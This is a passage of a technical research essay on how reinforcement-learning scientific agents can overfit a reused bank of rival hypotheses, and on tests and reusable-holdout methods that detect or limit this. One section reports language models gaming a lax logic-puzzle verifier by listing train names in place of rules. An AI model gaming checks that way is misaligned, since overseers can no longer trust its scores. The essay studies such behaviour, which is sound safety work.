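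The model was solving its one practice problem almost every time within 100 training steps, but its performance on other problems kept improving for more than a thousand steps after that. It overfitted only after about 1,400 steps, when it had attempted the practice problem more than a million times. Its reasoning on that problem then became multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, while its reasoning on other problems remained readable and its accuracy on them stayed high.

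Memorising can be harmless if it affects only the familiar case. An agent that has memorised the experiments for one bank might still reason properly about new rival hypotheses. But it could also keep proposing the same experiments for other theories, which is more harmful than remembering the answer to one algebra problem.

Wang and colleagues' other results make it doubtful that the model learned much mathematics from the sail problem. The model could already do nearly all the steps before training. For some practice problems, most of the gain may have come from learning to present answers in the expected format. Training that only encouraged more varied output, with no reward for correct answers, raised the score by 27.4 points. Mahmoud and colleagues point to later work by Shao and colleagues (2025) that found large gains even from spurious rewards. This is another reason to doubt that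 such gains reflect what the reward was meant to teach.

A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that training on a single well-chosen maths problem also improves reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. This supports the original finding, but it doesn't settle whether the training taught new skills or made the model use skills it already had. If a model already knows how to design experiments but does so unreliably, a small hypothesis bank might be enough to bring out the skill. If it has to learn the skill from the rewards, CoinRun is the better guide, and the bank may need thousands of rival theories, which most literatures don't contain.

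### Would the explanations for harmless reuse hold for a bank?

A short strategy is less reassuring when the bank is small, because a memorised strategy can be short too. For the bank of eight rivals described earlier, "run A, B and C" earns the maximum reward and takes only a few tokens. In the toy bank of 50 rivals, the whole answer key is 50 bits, while a 32-token description can hold more than 500 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. A reproducer scored on the same bank would match the memorising agent, so the test would not detect the overfitting.

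The guarantee behind the reproduction test also weakens as the number of cases falls. With 32 tokens from that vocabulary, the reproducer's score could be off by up to 0.06 on 50,000 cases, 0.20 on 5,000, and 0.98 on a bank of 200 rivals. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the last figure guarantees almost nothing. Bertran and colleagues note that the bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, while real descriptions use a much smaller set of choices. Even so, the developer would have to score the reproducer on fresh rivals to learn whether the strategy is any good.

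Reuse may also be harmless because researchers tend to submit similar models. Mania and colleagues argued this in 2019, according to Bertran and colleagues, who also describe the other 2019 work below. A thousand models that mostly make the same predictions are much less likely to produce a lucky high score than a thousand independent ones. In the toy bank, the best of 1,000 independent policies scored about 0.73 by luck. If all 1,000 made the same choices for 45 of the 50 rivals and differed only on the other five, the best would score about 0.55 on average.

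An agent changes only slightly from one update to the next, so it may get some of this protection early in training. But the updates all push towards a higher score on the same bank, so after thousands of them the agent may be very different from the original.

Blum and Hardt's explanation, that people respond mainly to clear improvements, fits the success of one-bit feedback. It fits reinforcement learning badly, as noted earlier, and the algorithm Wang and colleagues used also rescales rewards within each group of attempts, so eight experiments that earn between 0.50 and 0.51 bits can influence the agent as much as eight that earn between 0.1 and 0.9. Reporting only clear improvements would also protect a small bank less than it protected these benchmarks. With the same limits of 50 submissions and seven improvements, the margin grows from 4.7 points for 5,000 cases to 23 points for 200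 rivals.

Two other explanations suggest that a bank may be harder to overfit. Zrnic and Hardt (2019) studied analysts with predictable habits, such as giving more weight to recent results, who overfit less than an adversary could. Their model also covers gradient descent, the usual method for updating a network's weights, so the worst-case bounds may be too pessimistic for reinforcement learning as well. Feldman and colleagues (2019) showed that a test set is harder to overfit when each question has many possible answers, because a score then reveals less about which answer is right. The same effect might reduce overfitting by an agent with thousands of possible experiments, though less than it would for a classifier, since many different experiments can separate the same rival hypotheses.

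These explanations also come from work that released far fewer scores than a training run does. Bertran and colleagues' explorers received at most a few hundred scores, while Kriz and colleagues' agent received at least 32,000 rewards. That agent still improved on other subjects, but a scientific agent would be at greater risk of overfitting if it could read the rivals' descriptions, because it could then learn a separate response to each one.

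## How can one tell that an agent has overfitted its bank?

A developer can look for adaptive overfitting by scoring the trained agent against fresh rivals, but a lower score proves little by itself, because the fresh rivals may be harder to separate. To correct for this, the developer also needs to score an agent that has never received reward from the bank, such as the same language model before training, against both the bank and the fresh rivals.

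### Comparing four scores

Suppose we make each rival hypothesis the true one in turn, and the agent scores a hit if its experiments identify that hypothesis. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Bank | Fresh rivals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Untrained agent | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The untrained agent had no chance to overfit, so its gap of 0.05 measures how much harder the fresh rivals are. The other 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 of the trained agent's gap is attributable to training on the bank. Training raised the score by 0.35 on the bank and by 0.20 on fresh rivals, again a difference of 0.15, so more than half of the improvement carried over. To find out whether reuse caused the 0.15 that didn't, the developer would still need the comparison agent described earlier, which faces new rivals at every update.

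The subtraction works only if harder rivals lower every agent's score by the same amount, but a strong agent may lose more or less than a weak one. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, avoid this requirement when they check language models for inflated benchmark scores. They score 20 reference models on the original benchmark and on a similar one, then fit a curve that predicts a model's original score from its score on the similar benchmark. In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the similar benchmark, so the curve predicts 37% on the original. The model scores 72% there, so 35 points are inflation. For a hypothesis bank, the reference models could be several language models that have never trained on it.

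In a test on 61 models deliberately trained on benchmark questions or rewordings of them, the method detected 98% of the models whose scores didn't carry over to new questions, while the best alternative detected 71%. An agent that only receives reward from a bank may be harder to detect, because it isn't trained on the questions directly.

With only a small set of fresh rivals, all of these comparisons are imprecise. A single score near one half on 100 rivals has a 95% margin of about ±0.10, and the estimate of 0.15 combines four such scores. If the bank also holds 100 rivals and the four errors are independent, the margin is about ±0.18, so the developer couldn't rule out zero overfitting. Scoring both agents on the same rivals helps, because a rival that is hard for one agent is usually hard for the other. In the best case, where the trained agent succeeds on every rival that the untrained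 one does, the margin falls to ±0.12. Even an unlimited supply of fresh rivals would leave it at ±0.09, since the bank is a sample of only 100. These margins also cover only one training run, and a second run with different random choices might produce a different gap.

### The same few experiments

The agent's choice of experiments can show what caused a gap if the developer compares it with the untrained agent's choices. Repetition, though an obvious sign to look for, is not enough on its own, because some models repeat experiments without any training on the task. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models a budget of 60 noisy measurements to find a good variant of a protein. On data from a real protein, GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 measured an average of 2.4 different variants and Gemini 2.5 Flash measured 3.9, and both spent most of the budget re-testing those few.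 Both re-tested less when given a list of untried variants, so they had apparently run out of ideas.

Proposing the same experiments for different questions is a stronger sign of overfitting. To test for this, the developer can replace the rival hypotheses with a set that calls for different experiments and leave the rest of the task unchanged. The agent will change its plan if it reasons from the hypotheses rather than repeating a memorised "A, B, C".

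Narrow coverage of the possible experiments is also an ambiguous sign of overfitting. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) asked agents to work out which of 20 fixed mechanisms was driving a simulated chemical reaction. In each of five rounds, the agent chose the starting concentrations of three substances. The researchers divided the possible concentrations into 18 boxes and measured how evenly the agent's choices spread across them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best agent, covered less of the space than evenly spaced sampling did, yet identified more mechanisms. It placed 26% of its experiments near the corners of the space, about the same as the 25% for a reference method that simulated all 20 mechanisms to find informative experiments.

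Good experiments can therefore cluster, but narrow coverage is worrying if the agent covered more of the space before training and now also does worse on new rival hypotheses. The agent's experiments may then be missing whole regions, as happened when Cang's agents found a hidden peak less often than random sampling would have.

### Rewording and renaming

An agent that understands a rival hypothesis should choose the same experiments after the developer rewords it or renames its variables, as long as the predictions stay the same. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, used a test of this kind on logic puzzles. Each puzzle described some trains and asked for a rule to explain which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car go east". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, and the checker accepted these lists because it only checked whether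 each train had the right label. When the researchers renamed the trains, the lists failed but genuine rules still worked.

GPT-5 and Olmo 3 models, which had been trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, produced such lists. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which hadn't, produced none. Since these models differ in many other ways, Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model with different checkers. With the ordinary checker, a gap opened between the model's scores before and after the trains were renamed, and it kept widening. With a checker that renamed the trains before scoring, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle, and the models were exploiting a lax checker rather than memorising a reused set. But comparing scores before and after renaming would also catch an agent that recognises rivals by their names.

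An overfitted agent can still pass the rewording test. An agent that always runs experiments A, B and C ignores the rivals' wording, so rewording them makes no difference. To detect this, the developer would have to relabel the experiments as well. If a language model supplies the rivals' predictions, the developer should also keep the original predictions for the reworded versions, because otherwise a change in score may come from that model rather than the agent.

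Dekoninck and colleagues rank failures by how little of the score carries over. They consider failure on reworded questions the worst, because the model has then learned only the exact text. Failing on new questions from the same source is less serious, and failing only on a different benchmark for the same skill is the least serious. The equivalent tests for a bank would use reworded rivals, new rivals and rivals from a neighbouring field.

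### An outcome that no rival predicted

The developer can also add an unexpected result, such as dying plants that recover after watering, and see what the agent does next. A good experimenter would water more plants or conclude that none of the four causes fits. An agent that has learned only to distinguish those causes may continue with the fungicide.

Untrained models often fail such tests too. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) had agents work through investigations based on 30 neuroscience papers and sometimes replaced a real result with a plausible false one. Many models did no better than guessing when they were shown the false results in isolation and asked whether they were valid. During an investigation, the share of false results that an agent immediately rechecked could fall below half. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because nobody asked the agents to judge the results during the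 investigation. An agent can also notice a problem and fail to act on it. In an example from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), an agent identifying a molecule noted that its proposed structure should produce a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the data showed three, then gave that structure as its final answer.

Cang's trials with Claude Sonnet 5.5 suggest that an agent is more likely to revise its leading equation when the surprise is large. In 19 trials, a measurement inside the hidden peak lay at least ten times the noise level above the smooth background, and the model added a peak to its leading equation in 16 of them. In 13 other trials the signal was weaker, and the model added a peak in only 2. The agents could see how far each measurement was from each equation's prediction, which probably made large surprises easy to notice. A developer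 should therefore plant surprises of several sizes and compare the trained agent with the untrained one at each size.

The agent also needs a way to respond. Yuh and colleagues' system and the one in *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) allow new hypotheses to be added, but a fixed bank doesn't, so the test should at least accept "none of these" as an answer.

### Testing once, after the search

Rivals stay fresh only if nobody uses them while the agent is still changing. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) followed this rule in *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction*, as Gallego did in the kernel audit. Their agents tried to improve programs that predict 36 properties of molecules, such as a drug's half-life in the body. In separate searches, the agents could change only how the program described molecules, only the prediction model, or only the training data. Each search ran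 for about 100 trials on the TDC benchmark and about 30 on two others, and the agents saw only validation scores. The researchers then froze the version with the best average validation score, retrained it and scored it once on test molecules whose measured values the search had never used.

| Benchmark | What the agents changed | Improvement on validation | Improvement on test |
|---|---|---|---|
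| TDC | Model | 4.1% | 0.3% |
| TDC | Data | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| MoleculeNet | Model | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| Polaris | Model | 6.6% | 4.2% |
| Polaris | Data | 2.2% | −1.9% |

Each figure is relative to the original program's score on the same molecules. This corrects for a harder test set, much as the untrained agent does above. Ning and colleagues think the Polaris data search failed because the added data came from laboratory tests unlike those in the benchmark. They attribute the loss in the first row to picking the best of 100 trials on a small validation set.

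Saved versions from that search complicate the explanation. The gap was already 3.5 percentage points in the earliest re-scored version and 3.3 points in the latest. Between those two versions, the validation score rose by 1.4 points and the test score by 1.6, so the later trials brought real improvement. This pattern, which the final scores alone would not show, looks more like early luck, or a lasting difference between the two sets of molecules, than like overfitting that builds up with every trial.

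In *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), coding agents wrote programs that play games, including a roguelike whose levels depend on a random seed. The researchers kept about 5,000 versions, covering the whole development histories of roughly 140 sessions, and later scored them on hidden exams. The roguelike exam used 80 seeds. In 65 of the 91 roguelike sessions that the agents ended themselves, the last check of the finished program included no new seeds.

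A raw gap between an agent's own measurements and its exam score can be misleading. Depending on the model and game, the typical measurement ranged from 24 points below the exam score to 19 points above it, mainly because the agents' seeds were harder or easier than the exam's. Choosing among saved versions also introduced error. When Huang and Xiao picked each session's best version by its exam score, it seemed to beat the finished program by a median of 0.05 on the exam's scale. When they picked it on half of the seeds and scored it on the other half, the advantage shrank to 0.01. A developer who uses fresh rivals to choose among saved agents should likewise choose with half of the rivals and score with the other half.

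Huang and Xiao also tested the effect of reuse directly. They paused sessions and continued each in two copies. One copy kept checking its program on familiar seeds, while the other received new seeds from the same source. With Claude Fable 5, nine of the twelve pairs finished, and the copy with new seeds produced the better program in all nine. Its average advantage was 12.4 points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 20.1). Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 showed no clear effect, perhaps because most of the Opus programs were already near a perfect score and some Sonnet sessions never ran the check. This experiment is close to the comparison needed to detect overfitting to a bank, although the agents' weights stayed fixed and only their programs changed.

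### What one final test can certify

A single test on unused rivals gives a fair score for one frozen agent on one population of rivals. In the invented example, 0.70 on 100 fresh rivals means the true score is probably between 0.61 and 0.79. The test does not measure how the agent would score in other fields or how later versions of it would score.

A test on fresh rivals also stops being fair once the developer acts on the result. Suppose the developer requires a score of 0.60 on 100 fresh rivals. An agent whose true score is 0.50 has about a 3% chance of passing by luck. If the developer retrains and retests on the same rivals after each failure, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 44%, even if the true score stays at 0.50 (assuming the attempts' luck is independent). Each pass or fail is a reward release because it influences which agent the developer keeps, so the developer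 needs new rivals for the next certificate.

The developer can still score every saved version in one batch, because all of them existed before the first result and so count as policies fixed in advance. Ning and colleagues call this approach "certify-after-search" and contrast it with "constrain-during-search", which limits the information the search gets from its scores.

### Testing on real experimental data

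Real measurements can show that all the rival hypotheses in a bank are wrong, which the bank itself can't. But an archive contains only the experiments that somebody ran, so it usually can't score a new proposal. The GB1 data are unusual because the researchers set out to measure all 160,000 variants at four positions in the protein.

Language models may also have memorized the answers. Cui's agents did worse on papers published after their training data ended, which suggests that they partly relied on memory for the older ones. Karim and Keon guarded against this by replacing the amino acid names with scrambled letters, so that a model couldn't simply recall a good variant.

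Neither precaution makes an archive safe to consult repeatedly. The validation scores in the molecular study came from real laboratory measurements, yet most of the TDC model search's gain disappeared on other real measurements. An agent rewarded thousands of times on GB1 could learn which of the four positions matter most, even with new letters in every episode, because scrambling the letters leaves that pattern intact. It would then seem skilled at experimenting on GB1 but might be no better than before on another protein. A developer can avoid this by freezing the agent and then running its proposed experiments in a laboratory, since those results don't exist until training is over.

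## Can a hidden second bank be reused safely?

A developer can safely consult a hidden bank many times if it holds many independent rivals and reveals almost nothing while the agent's scores on the visible and hidden banks agree. Dwork and colleagues designed such a method, the *reusable holdout*, in 2015. A later refinement could allow 1,000 checks with a margin of about ±0.10 if the hidden bank holds 1,000 independent rivals, or about ±0.30 if it holds 100. Both methods were made for ordinary datasets, so applying them to hypothesis banks is an extrapolation.

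### How Thresholdout works

In the original setting, an analyst finds patterns in a training set and wants to know which of them are real. A second set, the holdout, stays hidden. The analyst sends each pattern to a program called Thresholdout, which does the following:

1. It computes the pattern's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, it returns the training average.
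3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average plus random noise and deducts one unit from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The threshold is noisy too, so the analyst can't work out the holdout average by finding the exact point at which the answers change.

A developer could apply the method to rival hypotheses by randomly splitting one collection into a training bank, which supplies the rewards, and a hidden bank. The score could be the share of rivals that the agent identifies when each is made the true one in turn. If the agent scores 0.70 on the training bank and 0.69 on the hidden bank, Thresholdout returns the training score, 0.70. If the scores later in training are 0.80 and 0.71, it returns the hidden score plus noise, perhaps 0.72, and the budget falls by one. The developer uses these answers to decide whether to continue training or which saved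 version to keep.

### Why only disagreements use up the budget

When the two scores agree, the developer receives the training bank's score, which they already had, and learns only that the hidden score is close to it. If the scores agree nearly every time, even a long series of answers reveals little about the hidden bank.

As with Bertran and colleagues' one-bit reward, the risk of overfitting depends on how many sequences of answers are possible. If at most five of 1,000 answers are disagreements, only about 8 trillion sequences are possible, which is about 43 bits instead of 1,000. Dwork and colleagues use this count to analyse SparseValidate, a simpler method that reports only whether a check passed or failed.

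Thresholdout also releases a hidden score after each disagreement, and its guarantee relies on differential privacy to limit what those scores reveal. Let *S* and *S*′ be two hidden banks that differ in a single rival. A method *M* has differential privacy at level ε if, for every possible answer *y*:

$$\Pr[M(S)=y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(S')=y]$$

In a bank of 1,000 rivals, replacing one can change the average score by at most 0.001. If the method adds noise with a scale of 0.01 from a Laplace distribution (symmetric with a sharp peak), the replacement can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^(0.001/0.01), or about 1.11. In a bank of 100, replacing one rival can change the average by up to 0.01, and with the same noise, the factor can be as high as about 2.7. A smaller bank needs more noise for the same protection.

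The limit also applies to whatever the developer does with the answers. Dwork and colleagues point out that any procedure that sees the data only through private answers is itself private, however the analyst chooses the next question. An agent selected using Thresholdout therefore can't depend much on any one hidden rival. But each additional disagreement allowed weakens the protection, because ε grows in proportion to the number allowed.

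### The experiment with meaningless attributes

Dwork and colleagues tested the method on random data. The training set and the holdout each contained 10,000 examples, and each example had 10,000 attributes and a label of plus or minus one. The labels were independent of the attributes, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new examples.

The simulated analyst measured each attribute's correlation with the label in the training and holdout sets. It kept attributes whose correlations had the same sign and were large enough in both sets, then chose the 500 with the strongest training correlations. The final classifier used a vote over these 500 attributes. With an ordinary holdout, the classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both sets, because the analyst had chosen attributes that correlated with the label by chance in both.

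When the analyst consulted the holdout through Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy was a valid estimate, though it could be off by up to the threshold of 0.04. (The result appears as a curve, without an exact figure.) In a second experiment, where 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

The overfitting in the first experiment took only one adaptive step. The analyst could have decided in advance to measure all 10,000 correlations, and only the final classifier depended on the measured values. A developer could make the same mistake without a long training run by using a hidden bank to pick promising features of an agent, then using the same bank to score the agent that combines them.

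### What the guarantee gives banks of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 rivals

The experiment used less noise and a lower threshold than the proof requires, so its success doesn't show what the guarantee covers. For a small budget *B*, the theorem requires a hidden bank of size:

$$m \ge \frac{1{,}536\,B\,\ln(4k/\beta)}{\tau^2}$$

Here *k* is the number of checks, τ is the permitted error and β is the permitted chance of failure. For 1,000 checks at ±0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1.7 million rivals per unit of budget. Even an error of ±1, which is uninformative for a score between 0 and 1, would require about 17,000. The theorem therefore provides no guarantee for banks of 100, 1,000 or 10,000.

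The number is so large because the noise has to be small enough that none of 1,000 noisy comparisons is likely to be badly wrong. But noise that small hides an individual rival only if the bank is large enough for that rival to have a tiny effect on the average.

Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, observe that worst-case bounds like this one often do no better than splitting the data and using each piece once. They derive a tighter bound for Thresholdout, but it is still weak at these sizes. With a budget of one and a threshold of zero, it gives about ±0.40 for 10,000 rivals and no useful guarantee for 1,000.

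Their main proposal, Guess and Check, gives much better results. The developer supplies a guess at the agent's true score and a margin of error, and the method checks both against the hidden bank. If the guess passes, the developer learns only that it passed. If it fails, the developer receives a rounded version of the hidden score, and later margins have to be wider.

The method spreads a total error probability of 5% over all possible checks, giving later checks a smaller share. If no guess has failed, the smallest margin it can certify at check *k* is:

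$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta_k)}{2m}}, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{0.05\,(6/\pi^2)^2}{k^2}$$

At the thousandth check, β is about 2 in 100 million. Each earlier failure reduces it further, because the method must allow for every point where the failure could have occurred and every score it could have released. The table assumes that the method rounds released scores to multiples of 0.05.

| Independent rivals in the hidden bank | A single measurement | Check 1,000, no earlier failures | Check 1,000, five earlier failures |
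|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.14 | ±0.30 | ±0.58 |
| 1,000 | ±0.04 | ±0.10 | ±0.18 |
| 10,000 | ±0.01 | ±0.03 | ±0.06 |

These are the best cases, in which the guess equals the hidden score exactly. If they differ by 0.02, the margin has to be 0.02 wider. Even so, reuse widens the margin surprisingly little as long as the guesses pass. The thousandth check has a margin a little over twice that of a single measurement, whereas 1,000 unrestricted one-bit answers from a bank of 1,000 would leave a margin of ±0.59.

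In simulations, Rogers and colleagues found that Guess and Check beat simple splitting once the dataset had at least 2,000 examples. In one run with 30,000 examples, four of 40,000 checks failed, and the certified margin was almost always within a factor of two of the actual error. Their simulated analyst asked mostly harmless questions, and the difficult ones became rarer over time. A training run may be less favourable, because the agent is rewarded for whatever raises its score on the training bank.

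### When the agent does overfit

Thresholdout uses the least of its budget when the agent hasn't overfitted, which is when it isn't needed. Once the agent has overfitted its training bank by more than the threshold, its scores on the training and hidden banks will probably disagree at every later check. A budget of five would run out after five such checks, and Thresholdout would then stop returning scores.

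The developer can avoid this by changing the guess. Dwork and colleagues note that their theorem still holds if the guess is something other than the training score. If a check shows that the hidden score is 0.09 below the training score, the developer can use the training score minus 0.09 as the next guess. Thresholdout would then use up budget only if the gap had changed by more than the threshold. A one-sided version ignores cases where the hidden score is higher, since those don't indicate overfitting.

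The threshold also has to suit the size of the banks. If an agent would identify 70% of all rivals in the long run and each bank contains 100 rivals, the two banks' scores will differ by more than 0.04 about half the time by chance. With 1,000 rivals in each bank, this happens about 5% of the time. A chance difference would also tend to persist, because the same rivals appear at every check. A threshold copied from the original experiment could therefore use up a small bank's budget before the agent had overfitted.

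Another option is to tell the agent only which version was accepted. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) developed REUSE, a method for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves. In each round, the system proposes several modified versions, and REUSE accepts one only if it beats the current version on a hidden set by a wide enough margin. The required margin grows with the number of rounds and earlier acceptances so that, with a chosen probability, every acceptance in the whole run is a real improvement.

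In a test of REUSE, a language model tried to improve a program for classifying forest cover. The hidden set had 2,000 or 10,000 cases, and each run lasted 200 rounds with up to eight proposals per round. Under other methods, up to 20.7% of acceptances were false, meaning the accepted version was no better than the one before. REUSE had no false acceptances, and its final programs scored within 0.04 percentage points of the best competing method's.

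A small hypothesis bank would benefit much less. Suppose REUSE allows a 5% chance of any false acceptance and divides each comparison's share equally between its two calculations. If a new agent and the current one get different results on 20 of 100 hidden rivals, the new agent could pass in the first round by winning 18 of those 20. By round 200, after five acceptances, even winning all 20 wouldn't be enough, because that would happen by luck about once in a million times and REUSE would require a result with a chance of less than 1 in 10²². With 1,000 rivals and 200 different results, the new agent would need to be about 14 percentage points better to pass at that stage.

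These guarantees don't cover information that reaches the agent by another route. In Bertran and colleagues' main experiments, the validation examples weren't in the agents' workspace, and the agents could get scores only through a program that controlled access. Telling the agents not to look at the hidden bank would not offer comparable protection.

### Families of rivals

The margins in the table assume that the rivals are independent, but published theories often come in families of similar versions, as noted earlier.

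Suppose a hidden bank holds 200 rivals in 20 families of 10, and the agent's results on two members of the same family have a correlation of 0.5. Statisticians can convert this to an effective number of independent rivals. The variance of the average score is larger than it would be for 200 independent rivals by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, because each rival shares some of its variation with nine others. The effective number is therefore:

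$$\frac{200}{1 + (10-1)\times 0.5} \approx 36$$

For a single measurement near one half, the 95% margin grows from ±0.07 to ±0.16. Adding more members to the same families would hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed 20/0.5 = 40 however many members each family has. Adding ten more families of ten would raise it to 55.

A formal guarantee is weaker still, because it can't rely on an estimated correlation. If the families are independent, the developer can average the scores within each one and treat the bank as 20 independent cases. The margin for the thousandth Guess and Check is then ±0.68 at best.

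Differential privacy doesn't solve this problem. It limits the effect of any one rival, but the effects add up when several rivals carry the same information. If replacing one rival can change the probability of an answer by a factor of at most 1.11, replacing a family of ten can change it by a factor of up to 2.7. Dwork and colleagues prove that some of their results hold even when cases aren't independent, but those results limit only the extra error that reuse causes and don't make the first measurement more accurate.

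Families also affect how a developer should divide the collection. If the developer assigns the 200 rivals to two banks at random, almost every hidden rival will have close relatives in the training bank. An agent that has learned tricks for these 20 families may then score equally well on both banks and still fail on a new kind of theory. Keeping all members of a family in the same bank would make the test harder to pass with such tricks. It would also leave only ten families in each bank, so the two scores would often differ by chance.

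### Rivals that the model has already read about

A language model's training data probably covers many of the published theories that a developer might put in a hidden bank. Sun and colleagues assume that the hidden set is independent of the system at the start of the search. Whether this prior exposure breaks the assumption depends on what the developer wants to measure.

The assumption can still hold if the aim is to measure performance on published theories and the developer draws the hidden bank from them at random. The model's training data may include the whole literature without revealing which theories were drawn. Its prior knowledge then counts as expertise, and the hidden score estimates how well the agent would do on the rest of that literature.

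The assumption fails if the developer wants to know how the agent will do on theories that the model hasn't read about. Suppose the agent identifies 85% of published theories, partly because it remembers the experiments researchers used to test them, but only 60% of new ones. It would score about 0.85 on both banks. Thresholdout detects only differences between the banks, and prior knowledge raises both scores, so Thresholdout would return about 0.85 each time.

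Two findings discussed earlier make this a realistic concern. Cui's agents did worse on papers published after their training data ended, and in Gallego's study, GPT-5.5 prepared for a held-out value that was a well-known public standard. Neither study used a hypothesis bank, so the size of the effect with one is unknown. A developer could estimate it by scoring the model, before reward training, on theories from before and after its training data ended, if the two groups are about equally difficult.

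### Hypotheses that nobody has proposed

A hidden bank drawn from the literature also has the literature's blind spots. In the example of the dying plants, if nobody has published drought as an explanation, an agent that never proposes watering can get a perfect score on both banks.

Thresholdout would correctly show that the two scores agree, without using any of its budget. Adding more published explanations would narrow the margin of error around the score, but it would not change the fact that the plants are dying from lack of water.

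## Does noisy, rounded or one-bit reward prevent the overfitting?

A developer can also restrict the reward the agent receives from the bank, but this prevents overfitting only if it limits what the agent can learn about the bank over the whole run, which is difficult over thousands of training updates. Random noise and rounding do little on their own. Reporting only new best scores works well when an agent searches by submitting finished policies, but it gives a reinforcement learning algorithm almost nothing to learn from. The evidence comes from leaderboards, maths problems and programming tasks rather than hypothesis banks.

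### Noise averages out

Suppose the developer adds a random number ξ, with an average of zero, to every reward *r*. The expected reward doesn't change:

$$\mathbb{E}[r + \xi] = r + \mathbb{E}[\xi] = r$$

The policy that scores best against the bank is the same with or without noise, so noise only delays the agent in finding it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the agent can't tell from a single reward whether an experiment's true average reward is 0.50 or 0.55. But if it proposes the same experiment 400 times, the standard deviation of the average reward it observes falls to 0.2/√400 = 0.01, and the difference is obvious.

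The agent can overcome noise without resubmitting the same policy. In the toy bank of 50 rivals, the boosting attack described earlier scored about 0.99 by taking a majority vote among the better-scoring of 1,000 random policies. With noise of 0.2 on each score, the policies it keeps are correct on about 52% of the rivals instead of 56%. Trying about 9,000 policies brings the vote back to 0.99 on the bank, but it still scores 0.5 on fresh rivals.

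Random errors in a yes-or-no reward have a similar effect. Let *a* be the chance that the scorer marks a success as a failure, and *b* the chance that it marks a failure as a success. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) shows, the expected noisy reward is then a straight-line function of the true one:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = b + (1 - a - b)\,r$$

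If the reward is wrong for 20% of successes and 20% of failures, a success earns 0.8 on average and a failure earns 0.2, so the agent still does better by succeeding. The gap between these averages is 1 − *a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are the two error rates. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that this gap also matters when training compares several attempts within a group. As long as the gap is above zero, random errors change how fast the agent learns but not what it learns.

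Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short programming tasks. With random reward errors of up to 20%, its average validation score stayed within one percentage point of the score it reached without errors, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. If a model can learn to program despite that much noise, an agent can presumably also learn the quirks of a hypothesis bank.

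Repeatable errors are more harmful than random ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that claims of robustness are based on random errors, whereas practical checkers usually follow fixed rules. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), concludes that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the agent can find and reproduce the error. An agent can reproduce a bank's quirks at any time. In the fertiliser example, an experiment at 4 degrees separates the two programs every time because of an arbitrary cut-off, and noise only delays the agent's discovery of this.

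### Limiting each rival's influence

Noise protects against overfitting when no single rival can change a training update by more than a fixed amount. A program can enforce this by *clipping*, or scaling down any contribution that exceeds a limit. The noise then only has to hide one clipped contribution. The developer still has to limit the number of updates, because each one weakens the protection.

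Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, applied this to reinforcement learning on about 7,000 problems. One update runs as follows:

1. The program picks about 128 problems at random.
2. The model attempts each problem eight times, and a checker marks the attempts.
3. For each problem, the program combines the eight attempts into one proposed change to the model's weights and clips that change.
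4. It adds up the clipped changes, adds random noise and updates the model.

The model still learned with clipping and noise. Its accuracy rose from 49.1% to 51.6% on competition maths problems after 50 updates, and from 70.7% to 74.3% on school word problems after 100 updates. These gains were 85% and 90% of those from ordinary training. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the model gained 4.7 points, compared with 10.5 without clipping and noise. A control model trained the same way but without the reward signal hardly changed on any of the three.

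Zhao and colleagues wanted to conceal which problems the model had trained on, and they didn't measure overfitting to a reused set. Their runs used each problem fewer than two times on average. Their privacy level, ε = 8, would also be far too weak to prevent overfitting. Differential privacy limits how much one rival's presence can reduce the agent's chance of failing on it. Suppose an agent scores 0.5 on fresh rivals. Ignoring a tiny allowance in the definition, its average score on the bank can be at most:

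$$1 - 0.5\,e^{-\varepsilon}$$

This is 0.9998 for ε = 8, 0.82 for ε = 1 and 0.55 for ε = 0.1. In the competition maths test, adding enough noise for ε = 1 lowered accuracy by only about half a point, but the researchers didn't test anything stricter.

The privacy proof doesn't cover discrimination reward, because it requires each clipped contribution to depend on one problem alone. Zhao and colleagues warn that sharing a statistic between problems before clipping would invalidate the proof, and expected information gain is such a statistic because it depends on every rival in the bank. Removing one rival can change the reward for every experiment, so clipping each experiment's contribution doesn't limit that rival's influence.

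One solution would be to divide a bank of 1,000 rivals into 250 fixed sets of four, score each experiment against one set, and clip each set's contribution. Replacing a rival would then affect only its own set. But the bank would count as 250 cases instead of 1,000, and no experiment could score more than 2 bits. A run of 16,000 scored experiments would use each set 64 times, so getting the same protection as Zhao and colleagues would require much more noise than they used.

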